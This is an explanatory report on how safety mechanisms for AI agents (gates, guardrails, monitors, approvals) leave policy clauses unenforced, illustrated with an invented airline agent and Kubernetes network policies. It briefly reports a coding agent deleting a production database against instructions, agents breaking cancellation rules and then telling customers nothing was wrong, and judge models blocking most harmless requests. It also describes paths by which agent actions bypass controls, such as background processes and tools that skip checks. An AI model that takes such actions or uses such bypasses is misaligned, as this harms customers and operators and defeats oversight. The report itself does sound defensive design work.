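# Safety mechanisms that report which requirements they leave unenforced

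## What does it mean for a safety mechanism to leave a requirement unenforced?

A safety mechanism in an AI system is a component, or sometimes a human procedure, that keeps the system's behaviour within limits its operator has set. Examples include a filter that blocks harmful text before a user reads it and a permission check that stops a program from deleting files. Operators usually have many requirements, and a single mechanism usually covers only some of them. A filter for hateful language, for example, does not prevent an incorrect refund. Some mechanisms come with an explicit list of what they leave uncovered, so that another check or a person can handle it. When there is no such list, operators discover the gap when something goes wrong.

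A system that can act as well as talk can do more harm when it makes a mistake. It might cancel a booking, for example, rather than just write a bad sentence. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, defines an AI agent as a program, usually with a language model at its centre, that can take actions. It acts through tool calls, each of which names a tool, such as "send e-mail" or "run database query", and supplies the arguments.

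In this report, a policy is the full set of requirements a system must meet, whether or not they can be enforced. A clause is one of those requirements, small enough that someone can judge whether it is met, and enforcing a clause means preventing its violation. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) surveyed uses of the word "policy" and found that security engineers mean access rules, application developers mean constraints on what an agent does in what order, and AI researchers often mean norms of tone and conduct. The paper defines policy as requirements that a machine can enforce once someone has specified them. This report uses a broader definition because that one excludes the hardest requirements before anyone can ask who enforces them.

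Operators usually apply several mechanisms, called layers, to the same system. A gate is a layer that allows or refuses a tool call before it runs. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) defines a gate more strictly, as a function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject" without writing anything or calling a model. A guardrail checks what goes into or comes out of a model, and is often a trained classifier itself. Product vocabulary is looser. Microsoft's Foundry platform uses "guardrail" for a named collection of controls that can scan user input, tool calls, tool responses and final output, so a Foundry guardrail may contain a gate as defined here. A monitor examines behaviour and raises a flag but does not itself block anything.

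### An airline agent

Airline customer service is a common test case for agents, largely because of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces part of that policy. Before any change to the booking database, for instance, the agent must list the details and obtain an explicit "yes" from the customer. The example used from here on is a simpler, invented airline whose agent can change bookings, issue refunds and write to customers. Its policy has six clauses:

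- C1: identify the customer before changing a booking.
- C2: obtain a manager's approval for refunds above $500.
- C3: never refund a non-refundable fare.
- C4: send a confirmation after every change.
- C5: never disclose one customer's data to another.
- C6: never mislead a customer about their rights.

The airline runs three layers around the agent. Before any booking change or refund, a tool gate looks up the customer's identification, the manager's approval and the fare type in the airline's own records. An output classifier, which is a guardrail, scores each outgoing message and blocks those that appear to contain another customer's data. The classifier's developers have tested it only on English. A daily audit compares that day's booking changes with its outgoing messages and lists every change that lacks a confirmation. The audit is a monitor because it runs after the customer has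 already gone without the message.

### Instructing, detecting and preventing

The airline will also put all six clauses into the agent's prompt, which could be mistaken for enforcing them. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and distinguishes it sharply from mechanisms that block actions. The paper's leading example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Baracaldo attributes this to the operator relying on a written request when ordinary access control was available.

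An instruction shifts the distribution of what an agent is likely to do, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) measures this shift in one setting. Agents committed violations in 95.3% of risky cases when the prompt contained no policy, and in 40.7% when it contained the rules. The rate with the rules ranged from 25% to 85% depending on the model. So the airline should write its clauses into the prompt, but it should not count a clause as enforced just because the prompt includes it.

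Developers often rely on requests to the model. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a language model, and graded every constraint by how strongly the program enforces it. With a prompt-only constraint, the program asks the model to comply but doesn't check whether it did. With a code-checked constraint, the program tests the result and rejects or repairs a bad value. A capability-bound constraint holds because the model lacks the means to break it, for example because it never receives the tool. An airline that gave its agent no refund tool would enforce C3 at this level, but the agent then couldn't refund anyone. Of the constraints that developers placed in the request to the model, 67% were prompt-only.

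Detection is easy to mistake for prevention because the same software can often do either. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) distinguishes runtime verification, which observes an execution and analyses its trace, from runtime enforcement, which also controls whether an operation goes ahead. In the system that Shaw studied, one setting determines whether a rule is enforced. In "enforce" mode, a denied call does not run. In "observe" mode, the system records the denial but still runs the call, which lets operators try out a new policy without disrupting anyone's work, as *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) explains. Auditing finished runs is useful, but it can only detect violations that have already happened. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) audited 1,980 logged τ-bench runs in airline and retail service against rules that forbid certain completed actions, and found 46 violations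 of the airline cancellation rule.

Reddy and colleagues added a layer that prevents policy violations to agents that already had the airline policy in natural language. Without that layer, the tools would execute any well-formed call, whether or not the policy allowed it. Adding the layer's four gates raised the share of tasks that gpt-4o-mini, a small model, completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from the gate that checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation.

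### The residual

Write R for the set of clauses in the policy and E for the set that a mechanism enforces. The residual is what remains when E is taken away from R:

residual = R \ E

For the airline, R = {C1, C2, C3, C4, C5, C6}. The gate enforces E = {C1, C2, C3}, so its residual is {C4, C5, C6}. The classifier works on C5, but nobody has tested it on a conversation in Portuguese, so including C5 in its E without qualification would overstate the airline's evidence. One remedy is to split C5 into an English part and a part for other languages. Combining the residuals of all three layers raises similar difficulties, which are discussed in a later section.

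Residual risk, unlike the residual, is the chance of harm that remains after all controls are in place, including controls that work imperfectly. A clause in E can therefore still carry residual risk. *VIGIL* (2026) reports on a runtime monitor for agents that caught 69 of 72 real violations of the specifications it covered. Suppose a gate on C3 had the same miss rate, and in one year the agent attempted 1,000 forbidden refunds and forgot ten of the confirmations C4 requires. About 42 of the refunds would go through, so C3 would produce about four times as many violations as C4, even though C4 is in the gate's residual and C3 is not. A better detector would lower the residual risk without changing the residual. An operator needs to know both, because the residual identifies the clauses with no control, which a single risk estimate can hide.

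### How a clause goes unenforced

Sometimes a requirement goes unenforced because nobody wrote it down. If the airline never considered refunds to a card other than the one that paid, no clause covers them, and R \ E will not reveal the omission because R itself is incomplete. Weng and colleagues faced the same problem in code, where a missing check leaves no trace. They had one AI agent derive the constraints each model call should satisfy from a functional description, without access to the code. They then compared that list with what the code did. The programs did not fully satisfy 63% of the expected constraints, and only 5.3% of the call sites met all of theirs.

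A written clause can also be lost when it is translated into executable rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) requires a faithful translation to agree with the text on every authorisation decision in every state the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly because the text is ambiguous, and existing tools typically rely on a language model to translate it, with nobody validating the output. For C2, a programmer may reasonably write a rule that compares each refund with $500. Two refunds of $300 on the same booking would then pass without a manager, and whether that breaks C2 depends on what its author meant by "refunds".

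Other clauses depend on information the check does not receive. The airline's gate receives the agent's tool calls but not its messages, so it cannot judge C5 or C6. Similarly, a gate without the fare record could not apply C3, however well written the rule was. A control can also miss an action because of where it is placed. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect on a computer. For each control, they classify the outcome as checked, bypassed (the action ran without crossing the control) or prevented (something outside the policy, such as a network block, stopped it). By their analysis, five of the paths bypass every type of control placed above the operating system's kernel. One is a background process that outlives the tool call that started it.

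C4 fails for another reason. The gate could hold complete information about confirmations and still not produce one, since all it can do is refuse. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) makes this point about a gate on bookings, which can prevent a wrong action but cannot force a right one, and whose remaining failures are therefore omissions. (There are proofs about which requirements a mechanism of this type can enforce; they belong to the next section.)

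The last and most ordinary way a requirement goes unenforced is that the check is down when it is needed. The clause is in the rules, and when the check is running, it has the information and access it needs to enforce it.

### Fail-open and fail-closed

When a check returns no usable decision, a fail-closed system blocks the pending action and a fail-open system allows it. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which screens what developers send to coding agents, blocks on a timeout, an unreadable answer, a network error or an unrecognised verdict. The stated reason is that a leak of confidential data is irreversible, while a needless block is an annoyance.

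Many real systems instead fail open by default, letting an action proceed when the check on it breaks. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can attach their own checks to tool calls, and in most configurations a check that crashes or times out does not stop the call. Even a mistyped file path can disable the check, though the user sees an error notice when it fails to start. Setting the "onFailure" option to "block" makes such failures stop the call. The gates that Reddy and colleagues built also fail open and record the error, so that bugs in the gates don't block legitimate calls.

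There can be good reasons to leave a requirement unenforced. Gatekeeper, a policy check for Kubernetes (software that runs programs across a cluster of machines), fails open by default, meaning that requests go through unchecked when it is unavailable. OPA Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* describes how the stricter setting can lock up a cluster. If the cluster loses all its machines, Gatekeeper stops running. Adding a new machine then requires Gatekeeper's approval, but Gatekeeper cannot run until there is a machine. The default setting relies on a later audit to find violations that were let through, so it is sensible only if someone runs the audit and reads the results.

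### Silent gaps and gap reports

When a check does not happen, whether the action proceeds and whether anyone is told are separate design choices. STORM, an open-source research agent that Weng and colleagues examined, asks a language model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests the answer "Yes." or "No." The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No". It treats a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer as approval, and the result is indistinguishable from a real approval. This is a silent gap, meaning an unenforced clause that no part of the system reports.

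Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service also fails open, but it reports the failure. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the content filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and the response includes an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered". An application can check for that object and withhold the text. Shaw's system does something similar for tool calls. When a fail-open role gets no decision, the client software writes a durable "gap marker" to disk before the call runs. Both are small gap reports, which state explicitly what a mechanism left unenforced, in a form that another check or a person can read. These reports have no effect unless something acts on them, so a developer who never looks at the error object is no better off than a user of STORM.

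Those reports concern a single event, but a gap report can also describe a standing limit. Microsoft, for example, names the eight languages on which it trained and tested its text filters and warns that quality may vary in others. The airline's gate needs a report of this kind because it returns the same "allow" whether or not C4, C5 and C6 are at risk. A colleague reading the log could easily take "allow" to mean that the call complied with the policy. A usable report would state that the gate enforces C1, C2 and C3 on the calls that pass through it, cannot compel the confirmation in C4, and never receives the messages to which C5 and C6 apply. The classifier's report would state that it covers only English, so the airline could send its Portuguese-speaking customers to a human.

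## Why can no single check enforce a whole policy?

The airline's gate enforces three of the six clauses. Better engineering would let the gate enforce more of them, but not all, because most checks can only allow or refuse a proposed action, and some clauses require an action that nobody has proposed. Every check also lacks some of the facts, and a clause may depend on them.

### What a check can enforce by refusing

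In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out the limits of what mechanisms can enforce if they watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. The airline's gate differs slightly because it blocks a call and lets the agent continue, but Schneider shows that this option does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

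Such a monitor has to decide from the steps taken so far. It has no access to the future or to other runs that might have happened. Schneider derives three conditions that any policy it enforces must meet:

- The policy judges each run on its own, without reference to other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can repair it. The run might end at that point, and the monitor would then have let a violation through.
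- Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps. Otherwise there would be no moment at which to halt it.

If P(t) means that the finite run t complies, the condition about repair is:

if P(t) is false, then P(t followed by s) is false for every continuation s

Computer scientists call a requirement that meets all three conditions a safety property. The term is narrower than the everyday word "safety" and means that some identifiable bad event never happens. C3 is a safety property because issuing a refund on a non-refundable fare immediately violates it. C1 and C2 are also safety properties.

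C4 requires the agent to send a confirmation after a booking change. The run fails to comply until the confirmation goes out, but the agent can still send it at any time. The gate therefore has no later step it could refuse to prevent the violation. It could refuse the booking change itself, but that would also stop changes the agent was about to confirm. Schneider gives a close parallel from electronic commerce, where a monitor can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except provide the service. The monitor cannot make the seller provide it, because the seller can stop acting altogether.

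The airline could use that design. After each booking change, the gate would block every further tool call until the confirmation had been sent, so at most one change per conversation could go unconfirmed. This rule differs from C4 because it blocks an agent that changes two bookings and then confirms both, and it allows an agent to make one change and stop without confirming it. The gate would also need access to sent messages, which it currently lacks.

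Adding a deadline to C4 would not let the gate enforce it either. If C4 required a confirmation within ten minutes, every violation would happen at a definite time, and the clause would become a safety property. But the violation would be caused by time passing, which no gate can prevent. Schneider noted this exception, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built a theory around it by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In that framework, a monitor cannot enforce delivery within three time units of a request, but it can ban logins for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse the login. The deadline would still help the airline's audit, which could flag a missing confirmation as soon as the ten minutes had passed.

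### Adding more layers of the same kind

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity*, extend the result to chains of security components, such as those that process web traffic. Each component can copy, drop, rewrite or add to what it receives before passing it on. They prove that a chain can enforce a policy exactly if and only if the policy is prefix-closed, meaning that every beginning of a compliant run is itself compliant. The theorem applies to policies that a machine with finite memory can recognise, and it assumes the following:

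- Causal visibility: each layer works from its own memory and its current input, with no access to future events or to the results of later layers.
- Termination: the chain finishes processing every finite input.
- Transparency: compliant runs pass through unchanged and without delay.
- Soundness: everything the chain lets through complies.
- Maximal permissiveness: the chain refuses a step only if allowing it would take the run outside the policy.

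C4 shows why prefix-closure is necessary. "Change, confirm" complies, but "change" alone does not. The chain must allow or stop the change before it is clear whether a confirmation will follow. Transparency requires allowing the change if a confirmation follows, and soundness requires stopping it if none does, so no chain can satisfy both. To prove the converse, Alpay and Alpay construct a layer that tracks a prefix-closed policy and refuses the first step that would violate it.

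Such a clause is easy to check once the run is complete. A program reading the record only has to track whether a change is still unconfirmed, which is roughly what the airline's daily audit does.

A mechanism with more power than a gate can get around the limit. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, proved that monitors that can delay or insert actions can enforce more than safety properties. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this to a rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. A monitor that can hold a payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce this rule, but a gate can't, because it must allow or block the payment before it goes out and nobody can retract it afterward.

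Holding back booking changes would be awkward for the airline, since the agent often needs the result of a change before it can write the confirmation. It is more practical to insert the missing action by having the booking tool send a standard confirmation after every change. C4 would then hold whenever the mail system worked, and the gate would not need to act.

Measurements of real gates are consistent with this. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* describes a gate compiled from the airline policy in τ²-bench, a newer version of the benchmark mentioned earlier. With a 235-billion-parameter model, the gate raised the share of completed tasks from 39% to 54%, and no database change that broke its rules went through. However, 35% of episodes still contained a wrong change, down from 54%. The paper also examines 68 steps in separate project-management tasks that the agent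 should have completed behind a gate but did not. The agent declined the step in 17 cases and gave a wrong reference in 16. In the other 35, the gate's record wrongly showed the step as blocked.

### What a check can decide from the facts it receives

Those 35 errors came from bad information, not a lack of power. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, states exactly what information a check needs. Let q(z) be what the check observes of a situation z, and let f(z) be the true answer to whether the clause holds. A check that is always right exists if and only if situations that look the same always have the same answer:

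if q(z) = q(z′), then f(z) = f(z′)

A check that relies only on its observation must give the same verdict in any two situations that look identical to it. If the clause holds in one and fails in the other, the verdict is wrong in one of them. Conversely, if situations that look identical always have the same right answer, a list of the right answer for each observation would in principle be a perfect check. Huang notes that this proves only that the list exists, not that anyone can compute it.

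Suppose the airline's agent writes, "Ms Ortiz is on the 9.40 to Lisbon." The message is fine if it goes to Ms Ortiz but breaks C5 if it goes to her former husband. A classifier that receives only the text cannot distinguish the two cases, however large it is. It would also need the recipient's identity.

Huang compares the information available from three viewpoints:

- A gate has the agent's current context and the call it proposes, and can reject only tool calls.
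- The agent has the same context when it chooses its next action, which may be a message or a tool call.
- An assessor has the completed log, sometimes with extra records about the task.

If a gate can enforce a rule, the agent also has enough information at that moment to decide it. The assessor can decide any rule that the agent can decide at every step, provided the log preserves the information the agent had at each decision. The assessor can therefore decide the most rules, but only after the run ends.

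The airline's gate does not quite fit this order because it looks up fares and approvals in records the agent may never have read. This lets the gate decide cases the agent cannot, but the airline should log each lookup, or an auditor won't be able to reconstruct the gate's decisions.

The wording of a rule can also determine which mechanisms can check it. One of Huang's examples, from telephone support, forbids an agent to restore a line after a record has shown that its contract has ended. Worded this way, the rule covers everything the agent will do after seeing the record, which can't be checked yet. An equivalent version forbids each restoration if any earlier record showed an ended contract. A gate can check that, as long as the record is still in the context. When Huang replayed recorded conversations, a gate using this version rejected all 30 forbidden restorations. A rule that requires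 a diagnostic after every repair can't be reworded this way, because refusing calls cannot make the diagnostic happen, and C4 has the same problem.

### The recorded fare and the true fare

To apply C3, the gate reads the fare type from the airline's records. If a clerk has entered a non-refundable ticket as refundable, the gate receives the same information as it would for a refundable ticket, so it cannot decide both cases correctly. The agent and the auditor cannot do better if they rely on the same record. Huang proves more generally that no check from any of the three viewpoints can enforce a rule about the true state of the world if that state can differ between runs that look identical from all three.

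The gate enforces a clause against refunding any fare *recorded* as non-refundable, which is slightly different from C3. The two match only if the records are correct and up to date. That condition is an assumption, meaning something that must hold for a layer's claim to be true but that the layer does not itself ensure. The gate's gap report should include it, so that someone at the airline knows to compare the fare records with the tickets sold.

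A few errors in a gate's records can make it useless. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* tested this on project-management tasks by deliberately corrupting the gate's record of which steps were finished and which depended on others. With an average of about 0.8 errors per episode, the success rate fell from 98% to 72%. With 6.5 errors, it fell to 6%.

### When the facts are hidden from the agent

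*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* examines cases in which an organisation has the facts needed for a decision but the agent does not. Its benchmark, PhantomPolicy, has 120 office tasks involving e-mail and file sharing, half risky and half safe. In one task, a user asks the agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file, "Team Reference Sheet", is restricted to HR and managers, but this restriction does not appear in anything the agent can read.

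Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted every task with no policy in the prompt, and reviewers read all 600 resulting traces. These runs produced the 95.3% violation rate mentioned earlier. That figure does not measure how often such facts are hidden in real offices, because the benchmark's designers removed the policy labels from every tool response. They also told the models to get things done without asking unnecessary questions, which probably raised the violation rate.

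The researchers then ran two checks on the same traces. A content-only check searched for visible signs of sensitive material, such as dollar amounts and the word "salary". It caught 122 of the 304 violations, and its overall accuracy was 68.8%. 96% of its blocks were correct, so its main weakness was missing violations that looked innocent.

The other check, Sentinel, had access to the organisation's records of who each contact was and who could receive each document. For each proposed action, it updated a copy of those records as if the action had happened, then tested the result against seven rules. Sentinel caught 267 of the 304 violations and was 93.0% accurate overall. In ten of the cases it missed, it asked for clarification, which the researchers did not count as stopping the violation.

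Sentinel had complete records, which few real systems would have. In a separate simulation, it caught every violation when the records were complete but only about 52% after the researchers randomly deleted half of the entries. It also doesn't check the agent's written replies, so it would miss confidential information that the agent typed directly into a chat.

### Clauses that need judgement

Some clauses depend on facts that no record contains. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts agent policies by whether a check needs the current call, data from earlier in the run, the timing of earlier events, or the meaning of free text. It treats policies about meaning as ones that checks on the structure of a run can't enforce. C6 is one of these policies because it depends on whether a sentence is misleading, which no field in the airline's database shows. Checking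 C6 therefore requires a human or machine judge, which will sometimes be wrong.

Ray shows that any fixed set of information has a best possible trade-off between missing violations and blocking harmless actions. Combining several judges cannot improve on it unless they add information. In one experiment, Ray had 23 models judge 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attacks. With a target miss rate of 5%, every model's threshold had to be so low that it blocked everything. With a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. Calibrating on so few attacks tends to produce overcautious thresholds, so with a larger sample the models might block fewer harmless instructions.

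### Requirements about many runs

The airline might also want customers with identical cases to receive the same answer. A single conversation cannot show whether they do, so the same case has to be run several times and the answers compared. Requirements that concern sets of runs are called hyperproperties. According to Huang, no rule about a single run can cover consistency across repeated runs.

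Part of C5 is like this. Suppose a caller asks whether Ms Ortiz is on tonight's flight. If she is, the agent replies, "I can't discuss other passengers." If she isn't, it replies, "I can only help with your own booking." Neither reply reveals anything on its own, but a caller who has noticed the pattern learns the answer. As Schneider explains, whether information leaks in one run depends on what would have happened in others. The usual workaround is to enforce a stricter rule that applies to each run separately. The airline could require the same refusal every time, which an output check could enforce.

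### Deciding which clauses to enforce at run time

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, offers a rubric for deciding which requirements suit enforcement while an agent is running. A requirement is a strong candidate if it meets six criteria:

- The harm has to be prevented before the action, not assessed afterwards.
- Software can observe the necessary facts in advance.
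- The rule is precise.
- Applying it takes little social or ethical judgement.
- Mistakes are hard to undo.
- The outcome can be logged and attributed clearly.

Koch assigns other requirements to the design of the system, to human decision-makers or to later audits. In the paper's example of a purchasing agent, human approval for orders above €5,000 scores high, while a fair and contestable ranking of suppliers scores low. The rubric is a heuristic, and Koch has not tested it on deployed agents. Applied to the airline, it gives these results:

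| Clause | How it scores | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| C1: identify the customer | High on all six criteria | Gate |
| C2: manager's approval | High, once the airline defines "refund" precisely | Gate |
| C3: non-refundable fares | High for the recorded fare | Gate, with separate checks on the records |
| C4: send a confirmation | Precise and easy to log, but the airline can correct a lapse later | Booking tool or audit |
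| C5: protect other customers' data | Disclosure is irreversible, but facts may be missing and some cases need judgement | Restricted data access and a classifier |
| C6: never mislead about rights | Low on precision, judgement and evidence | Approved wording and human review |

Koch's advice to restrict an agent's access before adding runtime checks is especially useful for C5, because an agent that can retrieve only the identified customer's records has much less to disclose by mistake.

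None of the rubric's six criteria covers whether a check can do what a clause requires, so an operator using the rubric should add that as a seventh. The rubric sensibly steers C4 away from the gate, but for the wrong reason, which is that the airline can send a late confirmation. If the clause instead required the agent to send a safety warning before a passenger travels, the rule would be precise, the facts observable and the harm potentially irreversible. It would therefore score high, even though a gate couldn't send the warning.

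## What happens when a gap goes unreported?

When an unenforced clause leads to harm, some of that harm would have happened even if everyone had known about the gap, and the rest happens because nobody knew. Suppose the airline's classifier misses one disclosure a week in Portuguese conversations, and the airline learns of this after 20 weeks, when a customer complains. If the gap had been reported at the start, the airline might still have needed two weeks to move those customers to human staff. In that case, two of the 20 missed disclosures would have happened anyway, and the other 18 happened because the gap went unreported.

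The split depends on what someone would have done with the report, so it is always partly a guess. If the airline had no Portuguese-speaking staff and would have carried on regardless, all 20 disclosures would be due to the gap itself. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, covered in a later section, recorded gaps that nobody acted on. Failing to report a gap can also make things worse, for example if the airline stops reviewing Portuguese conversations by hand because it believes the classifier covers them.

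### Network rules that nothing enforces

Kubernetes runs programs in pods, which are small groups of containers that share a network address. By default, a pod can make or receive any connection. An operator can restrict this with a NetworkPolicy, a file listing the connections that certain pods may make or receive.

The API server, which stores the cluster's configuration, checks that the file is well formed and saves it. A separate network plugin then has to read the policy and block the traffic. The official Kubernetes documentation, *Network Policies*, warns that a policy has no effect without a plugin that supports it. According to minikube's *Network Policy*, a default installation of minikube, a tool for running a small cluster on one's own computer, has no such plugin. A developer there can create a policy meant to block all incoming traffic and see it listed in the cluster, while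 every pod remains reachable.

No error appears because neither component detects a problem. The API server's work ends when it stores the file, and it has no information about what the plugin can do. A plugin without policy support never processes the file. Applications keep working, so users don't complain.

Partial support can also block traffic that the developer meant to allow. Suppose a developer allows connections to ports 30000 to 32000, but the plugin does not support port ranges and applies the rule only to port 30000. The other 2,000 ports are blocked, and the developer soon notices that something is wrong, though not what. Developers therefore tend to discover gaps that block wanted traffic, while those that let unwanted traffic through can last indefinitely.

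The documentation lists other limits. For example, a policy that denies everything is guaranteed to stop only three protocols, and a new pod may start before the plugin has applied its rules. This list reports gaps in Kubernetes in general, but an operator also needs to know which ones apply to a particular cluster. Kubernetes' *Defining Network Policy Conformance for Container Network Interface (CNI) providers* describes how users had to work this out themselves, by checking whether their plugin supported policies at all and then whether it supported each feature they wanted. Contributors to the project also built a tool, Cyclonus, that applies automatically generated policies and tests which pods can still reach each other. They found issues in almost every plugin they tried it on.

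Kubernetes' *KEP-2943* (2021), an enhancement proposal, would have added a status field to the policy itself, where the plugin could report gaps as "conditions". Each condition had a type, a value (True, False or Unknown), a reason code and a human-readable message. A plugin that could not handle a port range might set "PartialFailure" to True and explain why. The proposal left the standard names for conditions unresolved and deliberately did not cover whether a policy had taken effect on every machine.

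The field appeared as an experimental feature in Kubernetes 1.24. To advance to the next stage, it needed support from two commonly used plugins. Red Hat's *Support NetworkPolicyStatus*, a ticket to add it to the Kuryr plugin, was closed as "Won't Do". The tracking issue, Kubernetes' *NetworkPolicy Status*, records that in June 2022 plugin developers "didn't have time to look into this". The project withdrew the feature in January 2023, and Kubernetes' *Remove/Withdraw NetworkPolicy Status* deleted the code in version 1.28. The proposal had noted that a shared field would mean extra work for plugin developers, because their plugins already reported such problems in their own formats.

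The status field would have helped the developer with the port range, but probably not the one using minikube, because a plugin that ignores policies would also ignore the status field. An empty field could mean that nothing enforces the policy, or that an older plugin enforces all of it and has never written a status. A safer design would have had the API server set every new policy's status to "Unknown" until a plugin confirmed the policy.

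The minikube developer could close the gap by adding one option when starting the cluster, so almost any harm from the exposed pods would happen because the gap went unreported. How often such harm occurs is unclear. The users in *KEP-2943* are invented, and the proposal cites no actual breach.

### Tools that run any well-formed call

The tools in Reddy and colleagues' airline benchmark do not enforce the airline's policy. The cancellation tool, for example, may check only that the booking exists, and not the rules on fares, timing, insurance and flights already taken. After a cancellation that breaks these rules, the agent may tell the customer that there is no problem.

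Reddy and colleagues ran gpt-4o-mini on 50 airline tasks, five times each, with and without their gates. The benchmark checked the final state of the database after each run. In 78% of the failures, the database was wrong but no tool had returned an error. Some of these may have been ordinary mistakes rather than policy violations, because this count includes any wrong final state.

Without gates, only 8% of the tasks succeeded in all five runs. An operator who tried a task once and saw it succeed would have learned little about whether the next attempt would succeed, and in real use there would be no error to prompt a retry.

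The researchers audited the gates by comparing each blocked call with the correct solution to the task. A block was correct if the solution also left out the change the call would have made.

| Gate | What it blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | Cancellations that the policy forbids | 161 of 161 |
| Read before write | Changes to a record the agent has not read in that session | 70 of 90 |
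| Passenger count | Changes to the number of passengers | 9 of 9 |
| Baggage allowance | Updates that misprice free bags or wrongly remove bags | 2 of 42 |

The improvement reported earlier persisted when the researchers ran each task 15 more times, with success rising from 30.8% to 43.1%. The gain was concentrated in the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. A stronger model, gpt-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, although the researchers did not repeat that test. The gates blocked at least one of its calls in 43 of 250 runs, so it still attempted changes that their rules forbid. Both models are now well behind the best available, and newer models may attempt fewer forbidden changes.

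The benchmark's retail tools, by comparison, already check many of their own rules and return an error when a call breaks one. Adding gates there did not help. On eight retail tasks, success went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance and that the researchers largely attribute to a bug in a gate.

It is hard to tell how much of the airline improvement came from closing the gap and how much from telling the agent about the violation. When a gate rejects a call, it prevents the change and gives the agent a reason, which the agent can use to replan. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these two effects. One way to do so would be to add a condition in which the forbidden change goes through and the agent then receives a message about the violation.

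From a gap report, an operator could have learned before launch that the cancellation tool checks whether a booking exists but not whether the policy allows the cancellation, and would have known to add a gate. The report would probably have helped the agent less, since it already had the rules and broke them anyway. In one task, the customer tells a false story to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without succeeded at most once in 16. The agents without gates needed a check against the database, which a warning about the tool would not have provided.

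The baggage gate stopped legitimate updates in 40 of its 42 blocks. A list of unenforced clauses would miss this fault, because an operator could truthfully record that a gate checks the baggage rule.

### Approvals that leave out effects

Some systems require a person's approval before an action runs. Suppose a manager at the airline approves "cancel this booking", and the cancellation tool also issues a $700 refund. The approval record is accurate, but the manager never approved the refund, so C2 goes unenforced.

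In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in coding agents. They sorted effects into six classes: starting processes, changing files, changing the session's environment, using the network, using containers (isolated spaces for running software) and using tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services. They compared 111 approval records with what happened when the approved commands ran. A record had a gap if it omitted a class of effect that the run produced.

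In one case, a coding agent requested approval to install the packages for Vite, a web development tool. The researchers classified the approval as covering a process, but the installation also ran a script that wrote a file. In another case, two agents called a documentation tool, and the record did not show that the tool would contact a remote server, although a 123-byte configuration file contained that information before the call ran.

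The researchers counted the gaps three times. The first count used only the explicit fields of the approval. The second added general knowledge about the command, such as that installing packages changes files. The third added project files that could be inspected before the decision.

| Records | Explicit fields only | Plus general knowledge of the command | Plus project files |
|---|---|---|---|
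| 60 constructed test cases | 30 | 15 | 13 |
| 40 shared test cases, run across several coding agents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 runs of real public projects | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| All 111 | 40 | 17 | 13 |

Someone with general knowledge of the command can fill 23 of the 40 gaps. The omission therefore affects an experienced developer less than a beginner or a program that reads only the recorded fields. In the real projects, the missing information was always available before the decision, but 11 runs are too few to show that this is typical.

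General knowledge is not enough when the same command can do different things. Zhang and colleagues kept the command "npm run build" fixed and changed the script behind it so one version fetched something from the network. By the limit Huang described, a rule that receives only the command cannot reliably allow the local version and forbid the one that uses the network.

These figures measure what the records omitted, not how often people approved something they would have refused. Only eight of the 40 gaps had evidence that someone or something had granted permission. None of the 40 met the researchers' full standard of proof, which also required linking the approval to the exact files and the resulting run.

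They also tested a remedy close to a gap report. Before each command ran, software predicted its effects from the project files and added them to the approval record. Across 17 workflows, the number of missing effects fell from ten to three. This caused more interruptions, because the policy required another approval in 17 of 18 cases. In nine of those cases, the run had no class of effect beyond those the command already implied. When the researchers applied a stricter rule to the recorded data, it required another approval in only seven of the 18 cases, but it missed two of the seven cases where the command alone had left out an effect.

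Failing to report an effect causes harm here only if the approver would have refused that effect. Developers expect a package installation to write files, so telling them each time would prevent little harm and might lead them to approve requests without reading them.

### Tools that bypass the check

A check can apply a clause correctly and still leave a gap if some tools never pass through it. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) found such a gap in their own system, which checks the tool calls of simulated agents that plan medical evacuations and military supply. One of its rules requires casualty records to stay within approved computer systems. Three of the five tools that could place a record somewhere did so without going through the location check.

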